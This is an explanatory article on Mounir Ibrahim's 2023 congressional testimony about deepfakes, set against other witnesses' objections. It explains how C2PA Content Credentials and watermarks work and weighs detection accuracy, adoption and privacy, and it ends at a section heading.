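# Mounir Ibrahim's November 2023 testimony to Congress on deepfakes and content provenance

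## The hearing and how Content Credentials work

Deepfakes are images, videos and audio recordings made or altered with AI to look or sound real. On 8 November 2023, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on them titled "Advances in Deepfake Technology". One of the four witnesses was Mounir Ibrahim, an executive at Truepic, which sells technology for authenticating images. He argued for provenance, a record of where content came from and how it was made and changed. The more familiar approach is detection, which means examining the finished content to judge whether it was made or altered with AI.

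The hearing lasted about an hour on a Wednesday afternoon. The transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2024), lists six members of the Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Government Innovation as present. Five were Republicans: Nancy Mace (the chair) and William Timmons of South Carolina, Tim Burchett of Tennessee, Nick Langworthy of New York and Eric Burlison of Missouri. Gerald Connolly of Virginia, the ranking member (the minority party's senior member), was the only Democrat. Ibrahim testified alongside David Doermann, a computer scientist at the State University of New York at Buffalo and a former program manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency; Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights organisation WITNESS; and Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University and the Democrats' witness.

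The subcommittee originally planned to meet on 24 October, without Ibrahim. The original notice, the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2023), names Doermann, Gregory and Dana Rao, the general counsel and chief trust officer of the software company Adobe. Connolly's spokesperson told Axios that the committee was postponing most of its hearings because House Republicans were still trying to choose a speaker. When the subcommittee did meet, Ibrahim was the industry witness. The change of company had limited effect because Adobe and Truepic both supported provenance standards. In February 2021 they had helped to found the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, along with Arm, the BBC, Intel and Microsoft. C2PA publishes an open technical standard, also known as C2PA, for recording provenance.

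Before Truepic, Ibrahim was a diplomat. He told the subcommittee that he was serving at the US embassy in Damascus when the Arab Spring began, and that he saw protesters beaten in front of him as they tried to document the violence with smartphones. He later advised two US permanent representatives to the United Nations. He said that similar pictures from other conflicts reached the Security Council, and that governments and others who disliked them simply called them fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a dishonest person gains when real recordings can be dismissed as fake.

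In 2023, Ibrahim described two parts of Truepic's business. Its Secure Controlled Capture product secured pictures as a smartphone took them, and hundreds of businesses, including Equifax and Ford, used it every day. Truepic also marked the output of generative AI systems as AI-made, and had just started partnerships for this with Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models, and the chipmaker Qualcomm. Ibrahim was therefore recommending to Congress the kind of product his employer sold. However, C2PA licenses the underlying standard free of royalties, so Truepic's competitors can build on it too.

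The two opening statements described much the same harms. Mace began with AI-generated pornographic images of girls at a New Jersey high school, which male classmates had shared, then discussed child sexual abuse material and false footage from Ukraine, Israel and Gaza. She worried that people would stop recognising reality, but she did not want to ban all synthetic images. She called Hunter Biden's laptop the "classic case" of the liar's dividend, saying that many in the media had falsely attributed it to Russian disinformation. Connolly cited a study that found 96 percent of deepfake videos were nonconsensual pornography, and he also mentioned telephone scams that use cloned voices.

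Mace and Connolly emphasized different remedies. Mace pointed to voluntary industry standards for embedding provenance data in a file, the approach Ibrahim covered in his testimony. Connolly wanted federal money for detection research and praised President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the week before, for its use of watermarks.

A watermark is a signal, often invisible, placed in the content itself, which a matching decoder can read. When Burchett asked him to explain the term, Ibrahim called it "an invisible algorithm that is attached to every image" that a generator produces. That description was loose, because the image carries a signal, not the algorithm used to write or read it. An image's watermark is in its pixels, whereas its C2PA record is normally stored in the same file but separately from the pixels.

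### One photograph, from capture to check

Under the standard, a file carries a signed record called a Content Credential, and the label that shows this record to viewers has the same name. The standard has grown since the hearing. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) gives 2.4 as the current version and extends the scheme to video, audio, PDFs and office documents. A still photograph remains the easiest example. Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a phone that supports the standard.

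As the phone saves the picture, it also writes statements about the picture, called assertions. In the photograph example from version 2.3 of the technical specification (C2PA, 2026), these include details of the camera, the GPS location and a thumbnail of the picture.

Phones commonly write GPS coordinates into a photo's ordinary metadata, outside the Content Credential. The seal on the file can protect those coordinates against later tampering, but the signer vouches for their accuracy only if the phone also copies them into the signer's own assertions. The phone can record the time from its own clock or get a time-stamp from an outside authority. A checker cannot rely on that clock to establish whether the phone's signing certificate was valid at the time.

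Next the phone computes a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file changes. One function that the standard allows, SHA2-256, turns a picture of any size into 256 bits. Call the function H and the bytes of the picture P. (P leaves out the stretch of the file where the record itself will go, since a record cannot contain a hash of itself.) The phone stores H(P) as one more assertion. Then it hashes each of the assertions in turn and lists the results in a document called the claim:

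- H(camera and location)
- H(thumbnail)
- H(the assertion that contains H(P))

The phone now signs the claim. A digital signature is a code made with a secret key that lets others check who signed a record and whether it has been altered. Checking requires only a public key, which the signer can share freely because it doesn't help anyone forge a signature. One signature is enough for the whole package because it covers the claim, the claim fixes every assertion, and one of those assertions fixes the picture.

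The key belongs to the phone or its software, not to the photographer. A certificate ties it to a named signer, typically a manufacturer or developer. The core standard does not cover the identity of the people involved, partly to protect their privacy, but those who want to add a name can use extensions.

The photographer sends the JPEG, with the record embedded in it, to a newspaper, where an editor crops out a parked car. If the editing software supports the standard, it keeps the phone's entry and adds a second one with its own signature, which notes the crop and contains a new hash of the cropped picture. The newspaper may also want to delete the location to protect the photographer. C2PA allows this, but the new entry must show that something was removed.

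After the crop, nobody can fully check the phone's entry against the picture, because the file no longer contains the original pixels. Instead, the editing software checks the original when it is imported and records the result in the new entry. A reader who sees that the photograph was taken on a phone is therefore relying on the software to have checked properly. That is reasonable, but weaker than checking the original oneself.

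Finally, the reader clicks the small "CR" icon beside the picture or uploads the file to a free checking site. The software verifies the signature on the newest entry, checks that the certificate was in date and that its issuer has not revoked it, and hashes the picture again to compare the result with the recorded value. If every check passes, the reader sees a summary of who signed, when and with what tool, and whether AI was used.

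Under C2PA's guidance, a credential is "valid" if neither it nor the content has been tampered with, regardless of who signed it. It is "trusted" if the signer is also on the C2PA Trust List, which covers certificates for hardware and software. C2PA opened a conformance programme in June 2025 to assess companies' products, and 54 products from 31 companies had passed by 14 May 2026.

### When the picture or the record changes

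If somebody repaints a single pixel of the flooded street in a program that does not support Content Credentials, and the old record stays in the file, the altered picture's hash will not match the recorded one. The checking software then cannot report the photograph as valid. C2PA says that any alteration has this effect, "however insignificant". The drawback is that saving the picture at a lower resolution also breaks the match, and the failed check does not show whether somebody did that or painted in a body.

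A forger could try to hide the change by writing the new hash into the record, but then the assertion would no longer match the claim. If the forger corrected the claim too, the signature would fail, and fixing it requires the phone's secret key. It is easier to discard the record and sign a new one with the forger's own key. That file can pass as valid, but it won't pass as trusted unless the forger has a certificate that traces back to the Trust List. Readers therefore need to look at who signed the file as well as whether the check succeeded.

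The same gap can also arise innocently. If someone crops a picture in an old program that doesn't support the standard and then opens it in one that does, the new signature covers the cropped picture. C2PA treats the new signer as implicitly vouching for the crop even though no entry describes it, so a sound chain of entries can still be missing a step.

Removing the record is much easier than forging it. Taking a screenshot removes it, and so does exporting the file through software that discards metadata. Axios reported in October 2023 that many online platforms stripped such data automatically, and Rao had planned to tell the subcommittee that democratic governments should adopt a policy against stripping credentials. Once the record is gone, the checking site shows that it found no Content Credentials, the same result it gives for a picture from a ten-year-old camera, so their absence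 is not evidence of anything in particular.

C2PA's own documents differ in emphasis on how readers should treat missing credentials. The deployment guidance advises caution with such content. The explainer's answer to whether people should distrust it is "Maybe", and it adds that the standard is not meant to create a two-tier system in which media without credentials is universally less trusted. Rao told Axios that he expected people to grow sceptical of important news without provenance once the tools were everywhere. If he is right, some of that scepticism will fall on honest people whose phones are too old to add credentials.

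C2PA has a partial answer to stripping. A publisher can keep a copy of the record in an online store and put an invisible watermark in the picture that points to it. Or the publisher can store a fingerprint, a value calculated from the pixels that stays much the same when someone resizes or re-encodes the image, and use it to look up the record later. C2PA calls a record backed up in either way a Durable Content Credential. It concedes that people can remove or fake watermarks and that fingerprint matches are probabilistic.

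### What a valid signature proves

If the photograph reaches the reader unaltered and the check comes back as trusted, the reader knows that the record has not changed since it was signed, that the picture is the one the record describes, and that the signer's certificate comes from an issuer on the list. If the signer's own assertions include the location, the reader also knows that the signer vouches for it, though it could still be wrong.

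None of this verifies that the scene in the street was real. If the photographer had pointed the phone at a high-quality screen showing an AI-generated flood, the phone would still have signed the image, because it was a photograph taken at a real time and place. A photo of a staged scene would also have valid credentials, as would a genuine photo that someone later published with the wrong caption. C2PA says that provenance "alone cannot tell you whether the digital content is true, accurate or factual".

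The record's reliability in practice is more contested. In one use C2PA has in mind, a human rights defender films police violence, and a verified credential improves the chances that a court will admit the footage. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a white paper that summarises a longer technical study of the specifications, calls C2PA a promising idea but advises against relying on it yet for journalism or legal evidence.

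## Ibrahim's case for recording origin at the moment of creation

Ibrahim argued to the subcommittee that people make better decisions when they can see where a picture or recording came from, and that its origin should be recorded when somebody takes the picture or a generator produces it. He did not offer this record as a test of whether the content is true.

Ibrahim began with how much now depends on digital content. "We have digitized our entire existence," he said in the oral statement printed by the House Oversight Committee. He said governments, businesses and private individuals all act on what they see and hear online. Three weeks later, in his *Written Statement* (2023), dated 29 November, he gave a Senate forum on AI examples. He listed decisions about whom to date, hire or vote for, and named insurance, lending and real estate among the industries that rely on photos and videos.

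Fakes damage those decisions when people believe them. Ibrahim told Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press, in April 2023 that he worried most about local cases. *Project Demonstrates Potential of New Transparency Standard for Synthetic Media* (Hendrix, 2023) quotes him as saying that people can establish within seconds that Donald Trump is not in handcuffs, but will find it much harder to show that a local principal never made a racist speech. He feared that such a clip could cause chaos where sectarian or racial tension already existed.

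At the hearing he said more about the opposite harm, the liar's dividend, which he called one of the biggest challenges, alongside nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. Townhall's report on the hearing, *Deepfake Technology Is Now 'One of the Greatest Challenges We Face'* (2023), quoted him arguing more fully that each new wave of fakes makes it more believable when somebody calls a real video fake. Those words are not in the oral transcript and presumably come from Ibrahim's written statement to the House. Connolly also sent him written questions for the record. The committee's printed volume lists the questions but prints neither their text nor any answers.

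The liar's dividend matters to the choice of remedy, although Ibrahim did not state the link. Somebody who filmed a real beating gains only a little from a detection tool that finds no signs of AI, because a sceptic can say the tool missed them. A signed record from the phone is positive evidence of the video's origin and is harder to dismiss.

He then said that there was no "silver bullet", and that viewers need to be able to tell what is authentic, edited or synthetic. C2PA's shared open standard could let them do so. He spoke of a "growing consensus" behind this and said that the Partnership on AI, a coalition that publishes guidance on synthetic media, recognised the standard as a leading way to disclose AI use. Truepic supports that coalition and helped found C2PA, so the consensus is partly among Truepic's partners.

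The last step of Ibrahim's argument is the weakest, because a standard can only inform viewers about content whose makers used it, and he did not want to make everybody use it. He told the Senate that credentials on real photographs should be optional, with photographers choosing a secure mode much as they choose portrait mode. That protects people who have good reason not to sign their pictures, but many authentic photographs would still circulate without credentials.

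### The answer to Burlison

Near the end of the hearing, Burlison asked Ibrahim how detecting deepfakes differs from authenticating content. Ibrahim described the difference as "a proactive measure versus a reactive measure." Detection, he said, is something "you do after the fact," when a system analyzes a video and tries to determine whether it is real. Provenance is recorded while a device or program is creating the content. As a phone captures an image, the software attaches the time, date, location and other details to the file and secures them cryptographically.

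This mild criticism is all he said against detection in his oral testimony. He gave no error rates and did not argue that detectors fail, as Doermann and Gregory did. His Senate statement does not discuss detectors. His answer can fairly be read as saying that judging content afterwards comes too late, but his only argument for this was about timing.

Ibrahim's argument about timing has some force. He told Congress that data added after a file is created cannot have the same integrity as data recorded at creation. If a newspaper signs a photograph the day after it was taken, the signature also protects any change made overnight. Signing in the camera avoids this problem, but it doesn't help with footage that already exists or fakes from generators that add no record. Somebody still has to examine those afterwards.

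Ibrahim suggested to Mace that open-source models, which many people use to make sexual deepfakes, could mark their output so that police could trace it and have it taken down. The mark would be added when the image was created, but investigators would read it after the harm was done. Because the victim already knows the image is fake, the mark's value is in helping to find whoever made it. In another answer on sexual deepfakes, he told Burchett that as more models adopted safeguards, more bad actors would have to turn to tools that were harder to use.

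### Interoperability and the trouble with watermarks

In the Senate statement, Ibrahim mainly emphasized interoperability, meaning that any platform, browser or device can read the record and add to it. He reasoned that people download, compress, edit and repost videos elsewhere, often within minutes, so a record that only the first platform can read is useless once the video leaves that platform.

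He used this to criticise watermarks that work only within one company's system. If only the company holds the decoder, the watermark can be robust, but nobody else can read it once the content leaves that system. If the company publishes the decoder, other platforms can read the watermark, but bad actors could use the decoder to remove it or add it to content where it does not belong. A forged "made by AI" watermark on a real video would help anyone who wanted to dismiss the video as fake. Ibrahim concluded that such systems "on their own" would not be enough at the scale of the internet.

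Three weeks earlier, he had described a similar system to Burchett. The generator would put an invisible mark on every image, benign or malicious, and a law enforcement agency could decode it. He said various organisations were looking at this idea, but did not say who else would have the decoder.

The two positions are partly compatible. A secret decoder suits police tracing an abusive image, who don't need the public to be able to read the mark, but it doesn't suit a voter watching a video on a phone. As the number of generators grows, police would need a decoder from each company, or one that all the companies shared, and every additional holder makes a leak more likely. People who run open-source models on their own computers may also be able to switch the marking off.

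C2PA's signatures avoid half of the dilemma, because the public key used to check them cannot be used to forge them. But a screenshot discards the signed record, while a robust watermark may survive one. C2PA can use a watermark to find a stored copy of a stripped record, but this works across the internet only if many different services can read the watermark. Ibrahim's objection to public decoders therefore applies to part of the system he was recommending.

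### Truepic's examples

Ibrahim supported the argument mostly with Truepic's own work. By his account, the company's capture tool, Secure Controlled Capture, had reached 150 countries as well as Truepic's large corporate customers. Of the work he cited, this tool is the most clearly commercial, and he told the House that businesses used it to reduce cost, risk and fraud.

The Ukrainian project fits his argument best, because it concerns evidence that a hostile government has strong reason to call fake. Truepic and Microsoft built a platform called Project Providence, which adds Content Credentials to photographs of war damage as people take them. Ibrahim told the Senate that the Anti-Corruption Headquarters, a Ukrainian group working with the US aid agency USAID, had used it to document the destruction of more than 600 cultural heritage sites. The group reported that prosecutors had opened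 at least ten investigations using the images. But opening an investigation requires much less than persuading a court, and the figure does not show whether prosecutors would have acted on ordinary photographs. The project also let Truepic publicly demonstrate the camera software it licenses to businesses.

The labelled deepfake was also a demonstration. In April 2023 Truepic and the studio Revel.ai released a video in which a synthetic version of Nina Schick, who writes about generative AI, delivers a message. Jeff McGregor, Truepic's chief executive, told Hendrix that hovering over a small icon in the top right corner opens a panel showing that the video contains AI-generated content, that Revel.ai made it, and when. He said Truepic had signed this information into the video file, and that the icon would disappear if anybody altered the video.

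If someone altered the deepfake, the icon would disappear, and viewers of the altered copy would see an ordinary video with no label when a warning would be most useful. The label also needed a player that supported the standard. McGregor said that neither the big video platforms nor independent players had adopted it yet, so Truepic supplied code for embedding the video with its label intact. The experiment showed that a willing studio could label its work, but it could not show what happens when somebody copies the video to a site that ignores the label.

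Ibrahim introduced Schick to the House as "an author". *Nina Schick*, an undated biography from the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, also lists her as an adviser to Truepic and to the AI video company Synthesia. It does not show whether she was advising Truepic when the video came out, but the connection matters to the estimate below.

Truepic's two newest partnerships extended Content Credentials to more people and devices. With Hugging Face, it offered tools that let anyone add the credentials to the output of open-source models. With Qualcomm, it had built signing into a phone chip, the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3. A protected area of the processor can sign both camera photos and images that AI generates on the phone. Ibrahim called this a "watershed innovation". He told the Senate that smartphones took an estimated 90 percent of all digital photos and would soon become the most used AI generators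 as well. A phone chip is therefore a sensible place for signing if the practice is to become routine.

All of these examples served Truepic's commercial interest, some more directly than others. McGregor told Hendrix that the company sold signing software and the certificates behind it, at "fractions and fractions of a penny" per certificate, and that every piece of content generated on the internet should be signed. At that price Truepic needs to sell an enormous number of certificates, and a government that encouraged signing would help it do so. The argument for interoperability also helps Truepic's competitors, but Ibrahim told the Senate that Truepic specialised in secure signing at the point of creation. He also mentioned that Microsoft, Adobe and Stability AI had launched or promised similar labels, which is better evidence than Truepic's own projects that the idea had support beyond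 one vendor.

### Where the 90 percent came from

The day after the hearing, the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* (2023) quoted Ibrahim as forecasting that 90 percent of new online content would be "wholly or partially synthetic" within one to two years. He attributed the forecast to "some estimates". He did not say it aloud at the hearing, so it too presumably comes from the written statement, and the committee gave no source for it.

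The closest match is a forecast by Schick, who told Yahoo Finance Live in January 2023 that "we might reach 90 percent" by 2025, as reported in PetaPixel's *90% of Online Content Could be Generated by AI by 2025* (2023). Ibrahim had worked with her that spring and may have taken the number from her, though nothing confirms it.

Europol's *Facing reality?* (2022), a report by the EU's police agency, attributes to "experts" the estimate that as much as 90 percent of online content may be synthetic by 2026. Its only reference for this is again Schick, in her 2020 book on deepfakes. Schick gave a narrower version in an undated article, *We need to talk about data*, where she wrote that some experts, whom she did not name, expected 90 percent of online *video* to be synthetic within five to seven years. She allowed that this might be ambitious. The forecast covers anything from video to all online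 content, and none of these versions includes a measurement or a method.

The period covered by Ibrahim's prediction ended in November 2025. The closest check on new material is a study by Graphite, a search-marketing firm, reported in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Graphite ran an AI detector over 65,000 web articles published between January 2020 and May 2025. Articles written mainly by AI briefly outnumbered human ones in November 2024, and after that the two were roughly equal. Graphite counted an article as AI-generated only if the detector attributed half or less of it to a human, so the count excludes articles with lighter AI editing, which would qualify as "partially synthetic".

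*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) counted pages that AI had only edited as well as those it had written. The study sampled 5.1 million pages from web crawls between 2019 and 2026 and corrected for the detectors' errors. By August 2026, about 24 percent of pages contained text that AI had written or revised. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, which implies that it was roughly 18 percent at the end of Ibrahim's two years. These figures include old pages still in each crawl, so the share among new pages could well be higher.

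The forecast, then, looks far too high for text. Neither study counted images, audio or video, the subject of the hearing. Both also relied on detection after the fact, because so little web content carries a record of its origin.

The error makes Ibrahim's case somewhat less urgent but does little to weaken his argument, because the liar's dividend does not depend on fakes being in the majority. He saw officials at the UN dismiss real photographs before generative AI was widely available.

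### The conditions he set

Ibrahim acknowledged to Congress that the standard needed wide adoption, because software that does not support it can accidentally break the chain of provenance records. He said social media platforms had to stop removing these records and start showing them to viewers. The public also had to learn what the labels mean, which he thought was perhaps the larger challenge.

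Far more tools now support content provenance than when Ibrahim testified, including dozens that have passed C2PA's conformance programme. Progress in passing credentials between those tools is less encouraging. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of journalists, researchers and technologists held in New York that June. One news organisation, a pioneer in using C2PA, described trying to carry credentials from the camera to the reader.

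At first, the software that the newsroom used to import photographs stripped their credentials, and the newsroom had to persuade the supplier to fix it. After the newsroom's archive supplier moved to a cloud system, further testing showed that the credentials were intact, though staff had thought they were lost again. By July 2026 the newsroom could keep credentials intact internally, but its publishing system still did not support them, so they disappeared before the photographs reached readers.

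This is one newsroom's account, so it is weak evidence of how often the same thing happens elsewhere. It does support Ibrahim's warning about accidental breaks, since one occurred in an organisation that was trying hard to avoid them. Signing at capture had worked, but the reader got no benefit from it because a later supplier had not done its part.

Platforms have changed less than Ibrahim hoped. In 2023 he said that most of them stripped data from the files people posted, and told Hendrix that their incentives were "just not aligned right now". Three years later, Schellmann and colleagues write that social media platforms still regularly strip metadata. Verification experts have long asked platforms to keep it attached, but even the social media companies on C2PA's steering committee have chosen not to.

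Public understanding is harder to judge. Ibrahim compared credentials to the nutrition label on food and said that explaining what they do not mean was as important as explaining what they do, since they don't instantly show whether something is true or false. He cited early studies from Oxford and the University of Washington as starting points and wanted federal agencies to fund more. The comparison is a little generous, because shoppers expect a nutrition label on nearly every packet, whereas credentials are optional and will be missing from many honest photographs.

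Newsrooms face this problem too, because many rely on freelancers or social media sources whose devices may not support the standard. They also sometimes deliberately send photographers into hostile places with unsupported cameras to avoid surveillance. Those pictures would appear beside credentialed ones, and nobody yet knows whether readers would think they were fake. It is also unclear whether a simple icon could replace the full record. Schellmann and colleagues suspect that a new label could weaken the standing of a well-known national paper while helping a local one, but they did not test this on readers.

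Ibrahim did not list the soundness of the standard itself among his conditions. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* examined the standard using formal methods, which use mathematics to check whether a protocol can do what its designers claim. It concluded in 2026 that the current specifications fail to meet their own security goals. The paper studied the published specifications, so the result does not show that anyone forged or altered the Ukrainian images. But a defence lawyer could cite the result in court to challenge the images' weight as evidence.

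## Objections from the other witnesses and members

The objections were mostly about problems provenance doesn't solve and people it might hurt. None of the other witnesses asked Congress to reject it. Gregory recommended it, and in his written *Testimony of Sam Gregory* (2023) he disclosed that WITNESS belonged to C2PA and had co-chaired its taskforce on threats and harms.

### Whether detection can work

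Doermann had spent years on detection and at DARPA started MediFor, a media forensics programme that aimed to detect manipulated images at scale, so his doubts about it carry more weight than those of a company selling the alternative. When Burlison asked him whether AI could recognise a deepfake, he said "Not reliably enough" and put the accuracy at "85 percent maybe". He added that each time researchers release a detector, adversaries can use AI to cover up the traces it looks for. In his *Statement for the Record* (2023), he described a race between the makers of fakes and the people trying to stop them, and doubted that the defenders would ever win.

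He also told Burlison that even an algorithm that works 99.9 percent of the time would produce an almost prohibitive number of false alarms on the big platforms. For example, suppose people upload 100 million files, of which 100,000 are deepfakes and 99.9 million are real. A detector that is 99.9 percent accurate on both would correctly flag 99,900 deepfakes and wrongly flag 99,900 real files.

| Accuracy | Fakes caught | Fakes missed | Real files flagged | Share of flagged files that are fake |
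|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99,900 | 100 | 99,900 | 50% |
| 85% | 85,000 | 15,000 | 14,985,000 | 0.6% |

If *a* is the accuracy and *p* the share of uploads that are fake, the last column is *ap* / (*ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)). Real files outnumber fakes by so much that even a tiny error rate on them produces as many false alarms as correct ones. At 85 percent accuracy, the platform would flag about 176 real files for every fake it caught.

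The result depends on how rare fakes are. If a journalist runs the same 85 percent detector on 100 suspicious clips, half of them fake, it will flag about 43 fakes and 7 or 8 real clips, so a flag will be right about 85 percent of the time. Doermann's point therefore rules out scanning everything and deleting whatever the detector flags, but the detector could still help an investigator who already has reason to doubt a clip.

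This is close to Gregory's view. He thought that detection at scale was unlikely to exceed 85 to 90 percent accuracy, even if it combined several techniques. The tools often need an expert to interpret them, and many work only on fakes made in certain ways. He said that members of the public who used online detectors had added to the doubt about real footage. But he still wanted Congress to fund the research, because somebody has to examine content that carries no provenance. He described a "detection equity" gap, in which journalists, human rights defenders and election officials lack the tools they need. When WITNESS analysed suspected deepfakes, it most often found the liar's dividend, in which people dismiss real footage as fake. A person falsely accused of faking a video needs help even if the video carries no provenance data. Doermann also asked for continued research funding.

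Overton objected that detectors make more mistakes about some people than others. In his *Testimony of Spencer Overton* (2023), he cited a 2021 study by Loc Trinh and Yan Liu of the University of Southern California, who tested three popular detectors and found differences of up to 10.7 percent in error rates by race and gender. They estimated that the detectors would be 1.5 to 3 times as likely to mistake a real Asian or African woman for a fake as a real white man. Overton also cited an audit that measured missed fakes. For every 1,000 deepfakes with white faces that a system caught, it could be expected to catch only 821 with Black faces and 694 with South Asian faces. These groups could therefore face more false accusations and have less protection from fakes. The studies are old for this field, but Trinh and Liu's explanation, that the training data contained too few people of colour,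 could apply to any detector.

Ibrahim never answered these points in detail. At the House hearing, he only contrasted reactive detection with proactive provenance. In *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* (2024), he left detection to another witness.

Tests since the hearing suggest that Doermann's rough figure was reasonable. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on content that had circulated in 2024, and no commercial detector reached 90 percent accuracy. On the image set, which contained 759 real pictures and 1,191 deepfakes from social media, the best commercial product was 82 percent accurate. Open-source models did much worse until the researchers retrained them on part of the new material. The best then reached 75 percent on video and 86 percent on audio. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) then showed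 that a simple open-source detector, which had scored 63 percent on the same images, could reach 81 percent. The commercial lead may therefore come mostly from better training data, which companies have to keep updating as generators change.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfake incidents, including real pictures that people had wrongly called fake. The best academic or government detector had an AUC of about 75 percent on images and 74 percent on video. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item, so 50 percent is no better than guessing. Paid products generally did better than free ones, but every detector struggled with real-world political deepfakes. Simple manipulations also weakened the detectors, especially on video.

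High scores on other tests may overstate how well detectors work. In *VendorBench-100*, Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) assembled 100 deliberately difficult images to compare 36 models. They warn that a detector can score well by picking up how a dataset's images were compressed instead of whether AI made them. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) examines how much of a benchmark a general-purpose image model could solve without forensic skill.

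Gregory has since helped build a broader test, described in *The Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS Benchmark for Deepfake Detection* (2026), which he wrote with Roca, Postiglione and colleagues. An earlier paper on the project, *MNW benchmark* (2025), describes more than 50,000 audio, video and image files from a wide range of generators. The benchmark's developers plan to keep adding output from new models, and report that most detectors still struggle to work across different generators.

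### Whether wrongdoers will mark their output

Timmons asked whether Congress could make marking compulsory. He told Doermann that his iPhone photos record where he took them, so perhaps the law could require AI-generated videos to carry a location, a date and an IP address. Doermann replied that the people making abusive deepfakes would not follow such a rule. Timmons answered that Congress could at least start with US citizens and punish violations, as states had done with revenge porn.

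Timmons then suggested that if real photos carry metadata, a video without any must be malicious, and AI could find and delete such videos. Doermann agreed "in theory" but objected that this would force individuals to mark their own content. He also warned that people could forge the metadata.

The objection that records can be forged is weaker for C2PA's signed records than for ordinary metadata, because the forger needs a trusted certificate to sign them. The bigger problem with Timmons's inference is that many authentic files, such as screenshots and pictures from old phones, also lack C2PA records.

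How strongly a missing record suggests that a file is fake depends on what share of real files also lack one. Suppose that all deepfakes and 95 percent of real files lack a record. A missing record then multiplies the odds that a file is fake by only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. If the platform with 100 million uploads deleted every file without a record, it would remove all 100,000 deepfakes and about 95 million real files.

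Wider adoption would help less than one might expect. If only 10 percent of real files lacked a record, a missing record would multiply the odds that a file was fake by ten. But there would still be about 100 real files without records for every deepfake. Deleting them all would affect a smaller group of people, many of whom had done nothing wrong.

In his written testimony, Overton cited the researcher Riana Pfefferkorn and noted that many people of colour use cheaper smartphones, which may not include verification technology. Courts might then discount their videos of police violence. Gregory called this kind of distrust an "implied falsehood" effect. He feared that it would discredit a citizen journalist who could not safely use the tools, while making a foreign state broadcaster that signed all its footage look more reliable.

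Timmons did not ask Ibrahim about his proposal to delete photographs that lack credentials. The proposal is hard to reconcile with Ibrahim's position that credentials on real photographs should be optional.

Ibrahim's answers to Mace and Burchett relied on the people who make generators to add marks and safeguards. He said marks would help police trace abusive images and take them down, and safeguards would push bad actors towards tools that are harder to use. Doermann was more pessimistic, telling Burchett that the technology was "a genie that is out of the bottle", since anyone could download it to a laptop.

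In his written testimony, Gregory gave the most specific reason to doubt that marking would work. With open-source software, a user can remove an invisible watermark by deleting the line of code that generates it. He cited an estimate that people had already made more than 11 billion images with models from three open-source repositories. He also mentioned Stable Signature, a promising fix from Meta that builds the watermark into the model itself, so there is no separate line to delete. It could help with future models but would not change the copies people already have.

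Even an intact watermark may not lead police to a suspect. A mark that identifies only the model reveals very little about who made the image if thousands of people run that model at home. Tracing an individual would require something like an account or device number in the mark, which raises the privacy problem Gregory wanted to avoid. Identifying the model could still help a platform find and review AI-made images, so Ibrahim's claim about taking images down is stronger than his claim about tracing them.

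*The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) describes an early case that tests both of his answers. DeepNude, an app released in June 2019, turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. The free version put a large watermark over each image, while customers who paid $50 got only a small mark labelling it "fake". After critical press coverage and a surge of downloads, the creators said they would release no more versions, but other people repackaged and shared the software. Two new websites offered a supposedly improved version for as little as $1 a photograph. The marks had not made the images acceptable, and users who lost the official app did not have to turn to anything harder to use.

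Making abusive deepfakes harder to create is probably still worthwhile. A teenager who wants fake nudes of classmates may give up if the easy apps refuse, even if a determined abuser will not. Ibrahim claimed little more than this, telling Burchett only that such a shift "would be beneficial".

### Whether provenance exposes the people who film

Burlison asked Gregory how to authenticate content without creating a surveillance state. Gregory replied that the record should show how a piece of media was made but not who made it. A viewer may need to know that AI altered part of a video, but does not need to know which political satirist made it.

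In his written testimony, he went further, arguing that nobody should have to give up personal information to use a generator and that the system should be hard for authoritarian governments to use against their citizens. He accepted that the law might require people to disclose AI use in a few specific cases. For anything made without AI, he wanted provenance always to be optional and people to be able to remove sensitive details from the record. He pointed to the "real name" rules of social media platforms, which had shown that many people, such as survivors of domestic violence, need anonymity.

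Ibrahim largely agreed. He wanted credentials on real photographs to be optional, and he told the Senate forum that the standard let creators control what information to include. In his 2024 testimony, he again said that people using phones with the Qualcomm chip could choose whether to tag their real photographs.

Gregory's rule is easier to apply to AI images than to real footage. For an AI image, it may be enough to record which tool made it. Ibrahim's case for signing photographs depends much more on recording the time and place, which make a picture of a beating more useful as evidence but also show where the photographer was standing. Schellmann and colleagues point out that a newsroom that publishes the full record could expose a reporter or an anonymous source, and in some countries might break privacy law. They add that authoritarian governments could use the camera data to track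 reporters.

Leaving out the name and location does not fully solve this. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (2026) explains that if a device signs several files with the same certificate, anyone can tell that they came from the same signer, even if the certificate names nobody. Suppose a protester posts a video of police violence anonymously and a holiday photo under her own name. If her phone signed both with one certificate, the police could connect them. Google's Pixel 10 phone uses a new certificate for each picture, so the public cannot link two pictures, but the company that issued the certificates can still recognise each one. Ibrahim's employer, Truepic, also issues certificates, so this concern applies to it as well as to phone makers.

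Opting in could also become less voluntary over time. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that the specifications call for opt-in use and let people remove some sensitive details, but that companies building on the standard could override those protections. It also says that C2PA's own assessment of possible harms includes enforced suppression of speech. Pressure to opt in could come from customers too, and would grow as the records became more useful. If insurers accepted only signed photographs, people making claims would have little choice, even if their phones let them turn signing off.

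### Whether provenance helps victims of sexual deepfakes

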